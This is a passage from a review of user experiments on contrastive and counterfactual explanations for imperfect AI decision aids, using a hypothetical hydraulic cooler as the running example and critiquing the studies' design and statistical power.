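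Knowing the decisive factor did not clearly help people predict the aid's advice, as the groups' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .264). People who had seen rules rated their understanding of the aid higher than people without explanations did (p = .001). However, self-rated understanding had practically no correlation with correct predictions (r = −.007) and only a weak, non-significant one with naming the right factor (r = .192).

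In the second experiment, 45 other people used an aid that was right 66.7% of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues created the errors by changing some of the aid's thresholds. For instance, a temperature above 26 °C called for a higher dose, but the aid set this threshold at 31 °C. Participants first decided 18 practice cases, learning whether their decisions were correct, and then decided 30 more cases with advice.

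| Measure | Rules against no explanation | Examples against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | Better (p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .796) |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = .001) | No significant difference (p = .283) |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often (p = .049) | More often (p < .001) |

Van der Waa and colleagues found that both styles of explanation made people more likely to follow advice, including wrong advice. The result for rule-based explanations depends on excluding one participant, who followed only a third of the advice. The groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference between the three groups was not significant (p = .192). The experiment therefore showed no clear improvement in telling right advice from wrong, though with about 15 people in each group it could have missed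 a moderate benefit.

The design helps to explain this. The rules showed the aid's faulty thresholds, but participants could recognise them as faulty only if they knew the correct ones. Van der Waa and colleagues had deliberately recruited people without extensive knowledge of diabetes, who could learn the correct thresholds only from the practice cases. An engineer who has worked with a cooler for years might notice a wrong threshold at once. The two examples both described cases in which the advice had been correct, so they could not alert participants to the aid's mistakes, unlike the misjudged examples in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

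Van der Waa and colleagues think the explanations failed mainly because they gave no reasons for the rules, which several participants complained about. They did not test explanations that gave reasons.

The insulin results also seem to conflict with the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people made better decisions when the pictures came from five species instead of one. The results may differ because the bird display presented the alternatives evenly and let people compare them by eye, while the insulin explanations always justified the aid's choice.

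Two features of the insulin task limit what it can show about contrast. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, so they did not have to extract them from a working classifier. The advice also had only two possible values, so the foil was always obvious and any change that removed the fact produced the foil. A rule giving the threshold for the other dose was therefore both a contrastive and a counterfactual explanation.

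### Who chooses the foil?

The cooler's aid has three possible answers, so each report has two possible foils. When the aid reports "reduced performance", an operator who thought the machine was healthy will want a comparison with "normal", while one deciding whether the repair can wait until the weekend will want a comparison with "close to failure". The best foil depends on what the operator had in mind, which the sensor data don't show.

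When a question leaves the foil open, one solution is to compare the answer with every alternative. Winikoff's software does this and includes every item relevant to at least one possible foil. This is manageable with three states, but with twenty kinds of fault the explanation would lose most of the brevity that made contrast attractive.

Another option is to compare the answer with the state that has the second-highest score. In the invented table above, this is "close to failure", which scores 1.8, while "normal" scores 1.5. An operator who expected "normal" would then read about the flow, which is accurate but does not answer their question. Winikoff suspects that such a mismatch affected one of his results. His participants read about a robot that turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready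 to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because tossing had never occurred to them.

The operator could also supply the foil by giving their own judgement first. This produces exactly the right comparison, but it adds a step to every decision, and judging first can change how people respond to advice.

The foil can also be the state of another machine, or of the same machine at another time. Van Bouwel and Weber list both types of comparison. An operator might ask why this cooler has reduced performance while the one beside it is normal, or why it has reduced performance today when it was normal last week. The comparison over time may suit maintenance particularly well, because wear develops over time. The answer to the second question could be that the oil has become 10 °C hotter in a week at the same load.

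Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict the foil from other people's decisions. Their 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A simulated aid recommended an exercise and was right 71.4% of the time. To find a foil, the researchers trained a model on the choices of earlier participants who had worked without help. The foil was the answer this model rated most likely, excluding the aid's answer. For each feature, they then subtracted its contribution to the foil from its contribution to the fact, much as in the cooler table. A language model turned the remaining differences into prose.

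One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The aid recommended pilates, and the display also listed resistance training as the choice many people would make. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for flexibility. A conventional explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", listed every way pilates suited Natalie without mentioning an alternative.

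### Skill gained and accuracy with the aid

Buçinca and colleagues had participants answer five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and finally five more alone. They used the middle 14 to measure how well participants decided with the aid, and the last five to measure how much skill they had gained. All scores below are adjusted for performance on the first five questions, except the accuracy of the group without an aid, which is approximate.

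| Group | Correct alone afterwards | Correct with the aid | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.32 | about 0.30 (no aid) | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with participant's own answer | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Participants whose explanations contrasted the recommendation with a predicted foil learned more about choosing exercises than those given unilateral explanations (p = .02). The difference was 0.08, or 0.4 of a question out of five. During the 14 assisted questions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they accepted bad recommendations (overreliance). Across all the groups with an aid, participants answered only 14% of questions correctly when the advice was wrong, compared with 29% for people without an aid.

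The overreliance result may not apply to the cooler. Whenever the simulated aid was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and usually worse, so the contrast never drew attention to the correct answer. If the cooler's aid wrongly reports "reduced performance" and the foil is "normal", the operator will see the correct answer on the screen. The simulated aid's wrong recommendations were also the mistakes people were most likely to make anyway. Some participants who "followed" them would have chosen the same exercise without advice, and Schemmer and colleagues' counting method would exclude those cases.

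It is also unclear how much predicting the foil contributed. A further group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen foil and scored 0.41 afterwards, only marginally lower than the 0.47 with predicted foils (p = .09). If contrasts work by correcting a person's own misconception, comparing the advice with the person's own answer should work best. The group that saw this comparison scored 0.43, which was not significantly higher than the score with unilateral explanations. This may be partly because participants whose answer already matched the aid's had no foil and received a unilateral explanation instead. The own-answer group also felt less competent and less free in their choices than the group with predicted foils.

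A gain in skill would be valuable to a plant when the aid is out of service or when a new fault appears that the aid has no label for. Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately after 14 examples, so nobody knows whether the gain would last or eventually help people catch the aid's mistakes. The benefit also varied from person to person. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 0.52 afterwards, and those who scored low reached 0.42.

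### Preferences vary with the person and the context

If contrastive explanations suited the way people think, one might expect people to like them best. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to rank six styles of explanation. Each person read one scenario in which an AI system had made a decision about them or for them, such as refusing a loan, diagnosing a heart condition or recommending a film. Four of the styles were a complete list of causes, a counterfactual, a contrast with another person who received the opposite outcome, and a contrast with the person's own earlier situation. The other two compared the person with people who received the same outcome.

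Overall, the complete explanation came first on every measure: sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. Participants found it easier to separate important from unimportant information in shorter explanations, but thought the complete one helped them understand the decision better.

The ranking of explanation styles depended on the scenario. After a refused loan, the most popular styles were the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the user's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation, as did a comparison with a healthier person when the diagnosis was bad. Preferences also differed between individuals. In written comments, 13 participants disliked comparisons of any kind and 14 disliked comparisons with other people, while others welcomed them.

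Some of these preferences have little relevance to operators. An applicant may resent being compared with a richer neighbour, but a maintenance worker has no such reason to object to a comparison between two coolers. Ahn and colleagues also collected only rankings and ratings, which cannot show whether any style would have improved decisions.

Winikoff found a similarly mixed pattern in 104 responses to scenarios about a cooking robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios and full explanations in another two, with no significant preference in the rest. Median trust, on a five-point scale, was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone). But the medians for people who received no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from either.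 The length of the full explanations may therefore account for the difference in trust as much as the contrast does.

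## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the answer

For the hypothetical cooler at 55 °C, a counterfactual explanation might read "With a temperature reading of 47 °C, the aid would have reported 'normal'." This gives the exact point where the aid's answer switches, which the usual ranges of the two states didn't show because there was a gap between them. Software can find such points even for a classifier with 68 features, because it only has to try different inputs and record the answers.

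### How software finds a counterfactual

The usual starting point is a formula that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter published with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in 2018. They wanted to give people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected loan applicants, an explanation that did not require anyone to describe the model's inner workings. Their method looks for the input x′ that makes this expression as small as possible:

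λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input and x′ is an altered one. The model's output for x′ is the number f(x′), and y′ is a number that corresponds to the other answer. The first term penalises the squared difference between f(x′) and y′. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two inputs, so it penalises large changes. The weight λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second.

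Suppose the cooler's aid reports "reduced performance" whenever

(T − 48) + 2(10 − Q) > 0

where T is the temperature in °C and Q is the flow in litres a minute. At 55 °C and 9.5 litres, the score is 7 + 1 = 8. The aid reports "normal" once the score falls to 0, so 0 can serve as y′. Lowering T to 47 gives −1 + 1 = 0 and flips the answer. So does raising Q to 13.5, which gives 7 − 7 = 0. The switching temperature depends on the flow: it is 47 °C at 9.5 litres a minute, but 48 °C at 10 litres.

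If d is the sum of the changes, each measured in the standard deviations used earlier (2 °C and 0.4 litres a minute), then with λ at 0.05 the expression is smallest at 52 °C and an unchanged flow. The score there is 5, so the aid would still report "reduced performance". With λ at 5, the expression is smallest at 47.05 °C, just short of the boundary. Larger values of λ bring the result closer to 47 °C without reaching it. A programmer can stop raising λ when the remaining gap is negligible, or set the target slightly beyond the boundary. With a target of −1 and λ at 1, the search ends at 46.25 °C, where the score is −0.75 and the answer is "normal".

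### Many true counterfactuals for one answer

Every pair of readings with a score of 0 yields a true counterfactual, and there are infinitely many such pairs, a problem known as multiplicity. The table compares three of these pairs, using three measures of distance from the actual readings.

| Temperature | Flow | Straight line, raw numbers | Straight line, standard deviations | Sum of changes, standard deviations |
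|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 °C | 9.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 55 °C | 13.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 48.1 °C | 10.05 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The closest counterfactual differs between columns. In raw numbers, the change in flow is closest, but only because a litre a minute counts the same as a degree. Once the units are comparable, the straight-line distance is smallest for modest changes to both readings, while the sum is smallest for a change in temperature alone. A counterfactual that changes few features is called sparse. This matters with 68 features, because nobody can use a statement that adjusts forty sensors slightly. But an operator who sees only "47 °C" may wrongly conclude that flow had nothing to do with the answer.

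A counterfactual can be close to the actual case and still be implausible. If the pump cannot deliver more than 12 litres a minute, no cooler has ever run at 55 °C and 13.5 litres a minute. The counterfactual is still true of the classifier, but it describes a machine that could not exist, and the training data contain no examples like it.

Designers also try to make counterfactuals actionable, meaning that a person could bring about the change. For example, a loan applicant can ask for less money but cannot become younger. For an operator judging advice, a value they can check is more useful than one they can change. Suppose the classifier also used the outdoor temperature and would have reported "normal" on a hotter day. The operator cannot change the weather, but can check another thermometer and discover that the outdoor sensor reads ten degrees too low.

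There was little evidence for these criteria when Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) surveyed the field in *Features of Explainability*. They counted over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and cited a review of 117 papers. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties their authors had recommended.

One response to multiplicity is to show several counterfactuals. DiCE searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the actual input but different from one another. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in a game. Another response is to show a region instead of a point, which *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval counterfactual. For the cooler, it might be "At 44 to 46 °C and 9.5 to 10 litres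 a minute, the aid would have reported 'normal'." Even at the least favourable corner of that region, 46 °C and 9.5 litres a minute, the score is −1, so the statement holds throughout. A small error in a reading would not make it false, whereas it could falsify a counterfactual that gives a single point exactly on the boundary.

### A different reading is not a repair

The main hazard for operators is that a counterfactual describes the model rather than the machine. An operator who reads that the aid would have reported "normal" at 47 °C might switch on an auxiliary fan. If the oil cools to 47 °C at the same flow, the aid will report "normal" and the operator will lose the warning, even though the fins are still clogged.

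Cooling the oil might not produce the predicted answer. The calculation lowered the temperature and held the flow at 9.5 litres a minute, but colder oil is thicker and may flow more slowly. If the flow drops to 9.3 litres a minute at 47 °C, the score is −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 and the aid still reports "reduced performance". Predicting the effect of a real intervention would require a causal model of the cooler, including how temperature affects flow, but the classifier contains only a rule for sorting readings.

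Research on everyday reasoning gives some reason to expect this confusion. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes an experiment about a person who chose one of two envelopes and could not solve the hard multiplication inside in her head within 30 seconds. When participants completed "it wouldn't have happened if…", they tended to mention her choice of envelope, which she controlled. When they completed "it happened because…", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as things within it. If people also expect an automated counterfactual to concern something controllable, an operator may take "47 °C" as a hint about what to adjust. None of the experiments below tested whether people make this mistake.

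A display can reduce the risk by referring to a "temperature reading of 47 °C", as in the opening example, rather than saying that the cooler "would have been normal at 47 °C". It could also list possible faults separately, so that operators don't use the counterfactual to decide what to repair.

The loan applicants Wachter and her co-authors had in mind face less of this problem. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant wants to change the refusal itself. If the software would have approved a smaller loan, asking for less is a remedy, at least while the bank keeps the same model. A cooler's condition, by contrast, does not depend on what the aid reports. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) mentions a bank clerk who has to approve or reject the software's recommendation. Like the operator,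 the clerk has to judge whether the answer is right.

The size of the change can help an operator judge whether measurement error explains the advice. If the cooler's thermometer is normally accurate to within 1 °C, ordinary measurement error cannot explain a reading 8 °C above the switching point, but it could if the answer would have switched at 54.5 °C. A large margin doesn't prove the advice right, because a badly drifting sensor or a classifier with a faulty threshold could also produce one.

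### Liking an explanation and predicting the aid

Experiments on whether people use counterfactuals in this way have measured how much people like them, how well people can then predict the aid's answers, and how well people make decisions.

Warren and colleagues separated the first two measures in 2022. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that calculated whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach was full. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one feature in fixed steps, such as one unit of alcohol, until the app's answer switched.

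In a training phase, participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and then saw the correct answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and a third saw only the correct answer. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The accuracy figures combine both phases.

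| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Participants who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the app's answers better than those who saw only the result (p = .003), but by only about two cases in 40. They did not predict significantly better than participants who saw causal explanations (p = .245), though they reported much higher satisfaction and trust. Their satisfaction and trust were not significantly higher than those of the group without explanations. Much of the apparent preference for counterfactuals therefore comes from the low ratings of causal explanations. A causal explanation such as "John was over the limit because he drank four units" adds little to a table that already lists the four units.

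Between training and testing, participants improved at cases where the answer depended on gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values each, but not at cases where it depended on units, weight or time, whichever explanation they had seen. A cooler's temperature and flow are also continuous, so this result is relevant to sensor readings. A display could convert them into bands such as "usual" and "high", which might be easier to learn, but the operator would no longer see the exact margin.

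Celar and Byrne repeated the comparison in 2023 with 177 people, and asked them to rate each explanation as they read it. Half used the alcohol app, and the rest used a fictional app for chemical safety, with the same underlying cases but unfamiliar technical terms. After 16 explained cases, participants predicted the app's answers to 16 new ones. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (p < .001), but predicted the app equally well with either (p = .71). Familiarity made more difference, as participants predicted 66% of the alcohol app's answers correctly and 56% of the chemical app's.

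### From predicting the aid to making decisions

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 other people to imagine that each new case described them, and to say whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The app had been right throughout, so decisions that agreed with its answers were correct. Participants who had seen counterfactuals made more correct decisions than those who had seen causal explanations (p < .03).

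That advantage came from cases with good outcomes, in which the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe. In cases with bad outcomes, causal explanations led to better decisions (p = .029). Celar and Byrne think the explicit mention of danger mattered. The counterfactual mentions the danger when the outcome is good ("would have been over the limit"), and the causal explanation mentions it when the outcome is bad. If the same pattern held for the cooler, a counterfactual would work best when the aid reported "normal", and a causal explanation would work best when it reported a fault.

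Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 participants, reversed every answer and explanation, so that the app was always wrong. Celar and Byrne still defined accuracy as agreement with the app, so a low score here meant that people had resisted its errors. When participants made their own decisions, they agreed with the app's answers in 43% of alcohol cases and 53% of chemical cases. Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ significantly on this measure (p = .36). People's knowledge of alcohol seems to have protected them, whichever form the explanation took. But an app that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that fails occasionally. Participants also decided the new cases without seeing the app's advice, so the experiments measured what they had learned from earlier explanations, whereas a plant operator has the advice and its explanation on the screen.

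Scharowski and colleagues argued in 2022 for keeping trust and reliance apart, and measured both in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023). For each of six apartments, 380 participants set a rent, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI and then set a final rent. One group saw no explanation, one saw which features had mattered most, and one saw a counterfactual. Average trust on the Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale was 5.01, 4.95 and 5.10 out of seven, respectively, and the differences were not significant.

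Reliance depended on the direction of the advice. When the recommendation was to lower the rent, the average weight of advice was 0.78 with counterfactuals and 0.69 without explanations (p = .02). When it was to raise the rent, the figures were 0.67 and 0.69. Across both kinds of recommendation, counterfactuals had no significant effect (p = .19), so the positive result appears only when the data are split by the direction of the advice.

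The experiment could not measure whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because there was no true rent to compare with. The program produced its number by raising or lowering each participant's first figure by a random 10 to 20%. Participants who saw counterfactuals were more willing to cut the rent towards this arbitrary number.

Byrne's review describes a similar effect on a choice with no correct answer. Participants chose between two programmes against a deadly disease. Both had the same expected number of survivors, but one had a certain result and the other a risky one. An AI system then recommended the programme they had rejected. Without an explanation, about a fifth to a quarter switched. When the system added that the participant's choice would have led to worse outcomes in earlier cases, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation did not seem to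 have this effect. These counterfactuals concerned the results of past choices rather than changes to a model's input, so the finding is only indirect evidence about an aid like the cooler's. But it shows that a counterfactual may persuade people even when it gives them no way to check the advice.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

The most encouraging evidence about wrong advice comes from a small clinical experiment. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) recruited seven therapists, averaging almost 13 years of experience, and ten laypeople. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth and assessed the quality of the movement on their own, then gave a final assessment after seeing a working neural network's output and explanations.

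Everyone used two displays, with eight cases on each. One showed the three most important features on a chart. The other showed the same chart with a written counterfactual, for example how far the elbow's range would have to change for the model to give a different score. The experiment therefore tested adding a counterfactual to the chart, not a counterfactual on its own. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the model was wrong in five out of eight.

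With the counterfactual added, participants made 29 more correct decisions out of 136, an increase of 21 percentage points. This is the net result of more correct decisions when the output was wrong and fewer when it was right, although Lee and Chew describe it as a 21% reduction in overreliance. The table shows the two cases separately, with denominators based on the five wrong and three right outputs that each person saw on each display.

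| Participants | Additional rejections of wrong outputs | Additional rejections of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists' rejections of correct and wrong outputs rose by nearly equal amounts. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in their criterion than an improvement in sensitivity. The laypeople's extra rejections fell mainly on wrong outputs, which suggests they became better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

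The therapists gained overall because most of the advice was wrong. In the earlier cooler example, 100 of 600 pieces of advice were wrong. If operators changed their behaviour as much as the therapists did, they would reject about 31 more pieces of wrong advice but also about 143 more pieces of correct advice. Operators might not react so strongly to an aid that is usually right, but the calculation shows how much the benefit depends on the aid's error rate.

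Comparing first and final assessments also suggests a smaller benefit. Lee and Chew scored assessments with the F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. Wrong outputs lowered the therapists' scores by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with the counterfactual added. The laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. Some of the difference in rejections may reflect views that participants held before they saw the model's output.

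With the extra explanation, decisions took 75 seconds on average instead of 57, and participants found the display less useful and more frustrating. Their average trust fell from about 74 to 45 out of 100. Lee and Chew see this as an improvement in one respect, because 45 is closer to the model's accuracy of 37.5% on these cases. Lower trust was justified here, but the experiment cannot show whether a counterfactual would also reduce trust in an accurate model.

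### Experiments since 2025

More recent studies have compared ways of generating counterfactuals. Suffian and colleagues used a game in which players with a limited budget fed an imaginary alien leaves from five plants, three of which affected its health. When a diet failed, one group could ask for a suggestion from DiCE and another for one from UFCE, a method that builds counterfactuals around the features a user is willing to change and the ranges they allow. A control group received no suggestions.

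The analysis covered 70 of the 101 people recruited. Both groups that saw counterfactuals identified the relevant plants better than the control group and scored higher in the game. Players with UFCE also scored higher than those with DiCE (p = .022), and UFCE was rated higher for satisfaction and trust. Two sets of true counterfactuals about the same model can therefore differ in usefulness.

The game resembles the loan applicant's problem because players wanted a better outcome and the model's prediction determined the alien's health, so following a valid suggestion was the right thing to do. An operator who treated the cooler's counterfactual the same way would be adjusting the temperature to get a better report.

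Röber and colleagues came closer to the operator's task in an experiment in which 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses. Each person saw a model's predictions either alone or with feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower. The interval version gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

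In the first 20 trials, participants saw the prediction and any explanation before estimating the true price. Those with intervals made smaller errors than those without explanations (p < .05), while the improvement with point counterfactuals was not significant (p = .079). In the next 20, participants estimated both the price and the model's prediction from the house's features alone, and no group did significantly better than another at either. Intervals helped people use a prediction they could see, but there was no sign that people had learned to predict the model.

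Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their comparisons do not establish their conclusion that intervals are superior to the others. The p-value was just below the usual significance threshold for intervals and just above it for points, which is compatible with equal effects.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. Those who had seen intervals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanations (p < .01), but only when all ten features of the house were visible. Choosing the model was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But participants chose before seeing the model's prediction, so the experiment measured their general willingness to use the model and did not test whether intervals would help them reject a particular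 wrong prediction.

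## Experiments on hydraulic maintenance

In three experiments at the University of Toronto, people judged the state of a hydraulic component with the help of an imperfect aid, the task that the hypothetical cooler represents. Each experiment had 24 participants. In 2021, Rajabiyazdi and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. In 2023, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson reported benefits from normative and contrastive explanations, and in 2025 they reported smaller benefits from adding counterfactual ones. According to the university's project page, *Evaluating Human Interaction with Explainable AI Systems*, one reason for such work is that researchers do not agree on which explanations, if any, help people reach their goals.

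### A simulated plant

The 2021 experiment ran on the Automated Reliability Decision Aid System, a simulated maintenance platform. Quispe G, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson had proposed it in *A Machine Learning-Based Micro-World Platform for Condition-Based Maintenance* (2020) as an open-source tool for testing explanations on people. The platform's training data apparently came from a test rig whose recordings are available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Condition monitoring of hydraulic systems* (2018). The rig repeated a 60-second load cycle while researchers varied the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, which stores oil under pressure. The public dataset contains 2,205 of these cycles.

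Participants saw a diagram of the hydraulic circuit, graphs of up to three sensors over 12 hours, and a table of probabilities. They could not have checked a random forest with 68 features, so Rajabiyazdi and colleagues chose five influential features for each component. The researchers also worked out the aid's estimates themselves, guided by thresholds from the original model. This is a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which experimenters produce the output of a seemingly automatic system.

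In training, participants learned a procedure for finding a component's state. They read the current value of each feature from the graphs and compared it with a threshold in the table, which gave a probability for each of the three states. They then averaged the five probabilities for each state, and the state with the highest average was the right answer. The aid also averaged the probabilities but gave each feature its own weight. The example table shows, with invented figures, how the two methods could disagree about the cooler.

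| Feature | Normal | Minor malfunction | Failure | Aid's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Motor power | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cooling efficiency | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Plain average** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| **Weighted average** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |

The aid reports a minor malfunction because it relies heavily on cooling efficiency. That reading comes from a "virtual" sensor, which is software that combines several real sensors, so it can be noisy. Participants learned a company rule that a virtual sensor within 0.5% of its threshold should have the least weight of the five designated features. If cooling efficiency is that close to its threshold here, the aid has broken the rule and its estimate is wrong. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues created four wrong estimates with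 faulty weights like these and four more by having the aid use a feature outside the designated five.

The experiment had a 2×2 design in which participants saw a graph of the feature weights, a set of decision rules, both, or neither. For the invented case, the graph would show a weight of 0.6 beside cooling efficiency. The rules took an "if–then" form and listed only features with a weight of at least 0.2, so they would list only cooling efficiency and its threshold. Both formats show what counted towards the aid's answer, but not what is usual for that state or how another state would compare, so neither is normative or contrastive. A threshold suggests a counterfactual, but the reader has to work it out.

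All 24 participants were chemical engineering students who had taken courses in process engineering and statistics. Ten had worked in process operations, for an average of nearly two years. Each person used all four displays, with 12 cases on each, in an order that varied so that practice would not favour one display. The aid was wrong in two of every 12 cases. The experiment took four and a half hours on average, spread over two days.

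### No significant differences

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues compared each display that had an explanation with the plain display. The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and a ratio above 1 means that participants did better with the explanation.

| Measure | Feature weights | Decision rules | Both | p for any difference |
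|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right state | 1.52 | 0.96 | 1.23 | .15 |
| Accepting correct advice | 1.61 | 0.88 | 1.19 | .12 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.43 | .83 |

The paper prints an odds ratio of 0.17 for accepting correct advice with both explanations, where the table has 1.19. The 0.17 looks like a misprint, because the coefficient beside it is also 0.17, and an odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient, which gives 1.19. Read literally, an odds ratio of 0.17 would mean that the combination drastically reduced people's use of correct advice.

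Trust (p = .73), workload (p = .75) and response time (p = .53) did not differ significantly between displays either. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also report no significant difference in participants' confidence in their answers, but their figures, F = 2.56 and p = .66, do not match. An F of 2.56 would correspond to a p of about .06, so the difference in confidence may have been closer to significance than reported.

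The explanations may have brought no benefit partly because nobody needed them. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues designed the task so that participants could complete it with any of the four displays. In the invented case, a participant with the plain display could average the five probabilities, get "normal" and reject the advice without knowing the aid's weights. An operator facing 68 features could not do this and would have to use the explanation or decide without help. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues acknowledge that people might have benefited more if the experiment had not restricted the features.

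### Two wrong estimates per display

The experiment was also too small to show whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Each participant saw two wrong estimates per display, so the result for each display is based on 48 decisions, compared with 240 for accepting correct advice.

For the display with both explanations, the coefficient for rejecting wrong advice was 0.35, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 0.44. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives odds ratios from about 0.6 to 3.4. If people rejected 60% of wrong advice with a plain display, the best estimate for the combined display would be 68%, with an interval from 47% to 83%, so the explanations could have done considerable harm or a great deal of good.

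Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant effect if there is one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows that 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. Here that would be an odds ratio of about 3.4, enough to raise the rejection of wrong advice from 60% to 84%. If the true ratio were 1.43, as estimated, the experiment would have had about one chance in eight of detecting it. Detecting a ratio of 1.43 with 80% power would take roughly 300 participants.

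Giving each person more wrong advice would also help, but it would lengthen sessions that were already long, because keeping the aid right five times out of six requires five more correct estimates for every extra wrong one. Raising the proportion of wrong advice would avoid this, but people may respond differently to an aid that is often wrong than to one that seldom is.

The questionnaires and response times had a somewhat better chance of revealing an effect. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, take 0.4 standard deviations as a typical effect in psychology. When every participant experiences both conditions, detecting an effect of that size with 80% power requires 51 people. With 24 people, the effect would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the same power. Brysbaert and Stevens also recommend at least 1,600 observations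 per condition for reaction-time experiments, but the Toronto experiment had 288 per display. The 1,600 figure comes from word-recognition data in which the conditions differed by about 16 milliseconds, so it is only a loose guide for maintenance decisions.

### What the four displays can show together

The 2×2 design allows a stronger test than the one Rajabiyazdi and colleagues used. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of analysing such a design. A multiarm analysis compares individual groups, such as feature weights alone against the plain display. A factorial analysis compares everyone who received a component with everyone who did not, so each comparison uses all the data.

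The published coefficients allow a rough factorial analysis. For choosing the right state, the coefficient for feature weights alone was 0.42. Adding feature weights to rules raised the coefficient from −0.03 to 0.21, a gain of 0.24. The average gain is 0.33, an odds ratio of about 1.4. If the four displays have similar margins of error, the standard error of this average is about 0.16, which puts the effect about 2.1 standard errors from zero, just beyond the usual threshold for significance.

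This is weak evidence that feature weights helped. It is based on rounded figures and an analysis chosen after the results were known, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Most of the gain came from accepting correct advice. The same calculation for rejecting wrong advice gives an effect of only 0.7 standard errors. The decision rules' average effect on accuracy was slightly negative and well within the range of chance.

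The same figures can be used to examine whether the explanations work better together. Kahan and colleagues say that two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether people also receive the other. The gain from feature weights was 0.24 with rules and 0.42 without, so the interaction is −0.18. Its standard error is about 0.31, so the rules could have cancelled the benefit of the weights or roughly doubled it. The experiment tested every combination of its two explanations but was too small to show how they combine.

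### Adding contrastive explanations

Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson studied the types of explanation described earlier. This account of their 2023 experiment and its 2025 follow-up is based on Gentile's short public summaries in *Publications*, which omit effect sizes and the name of the platform.

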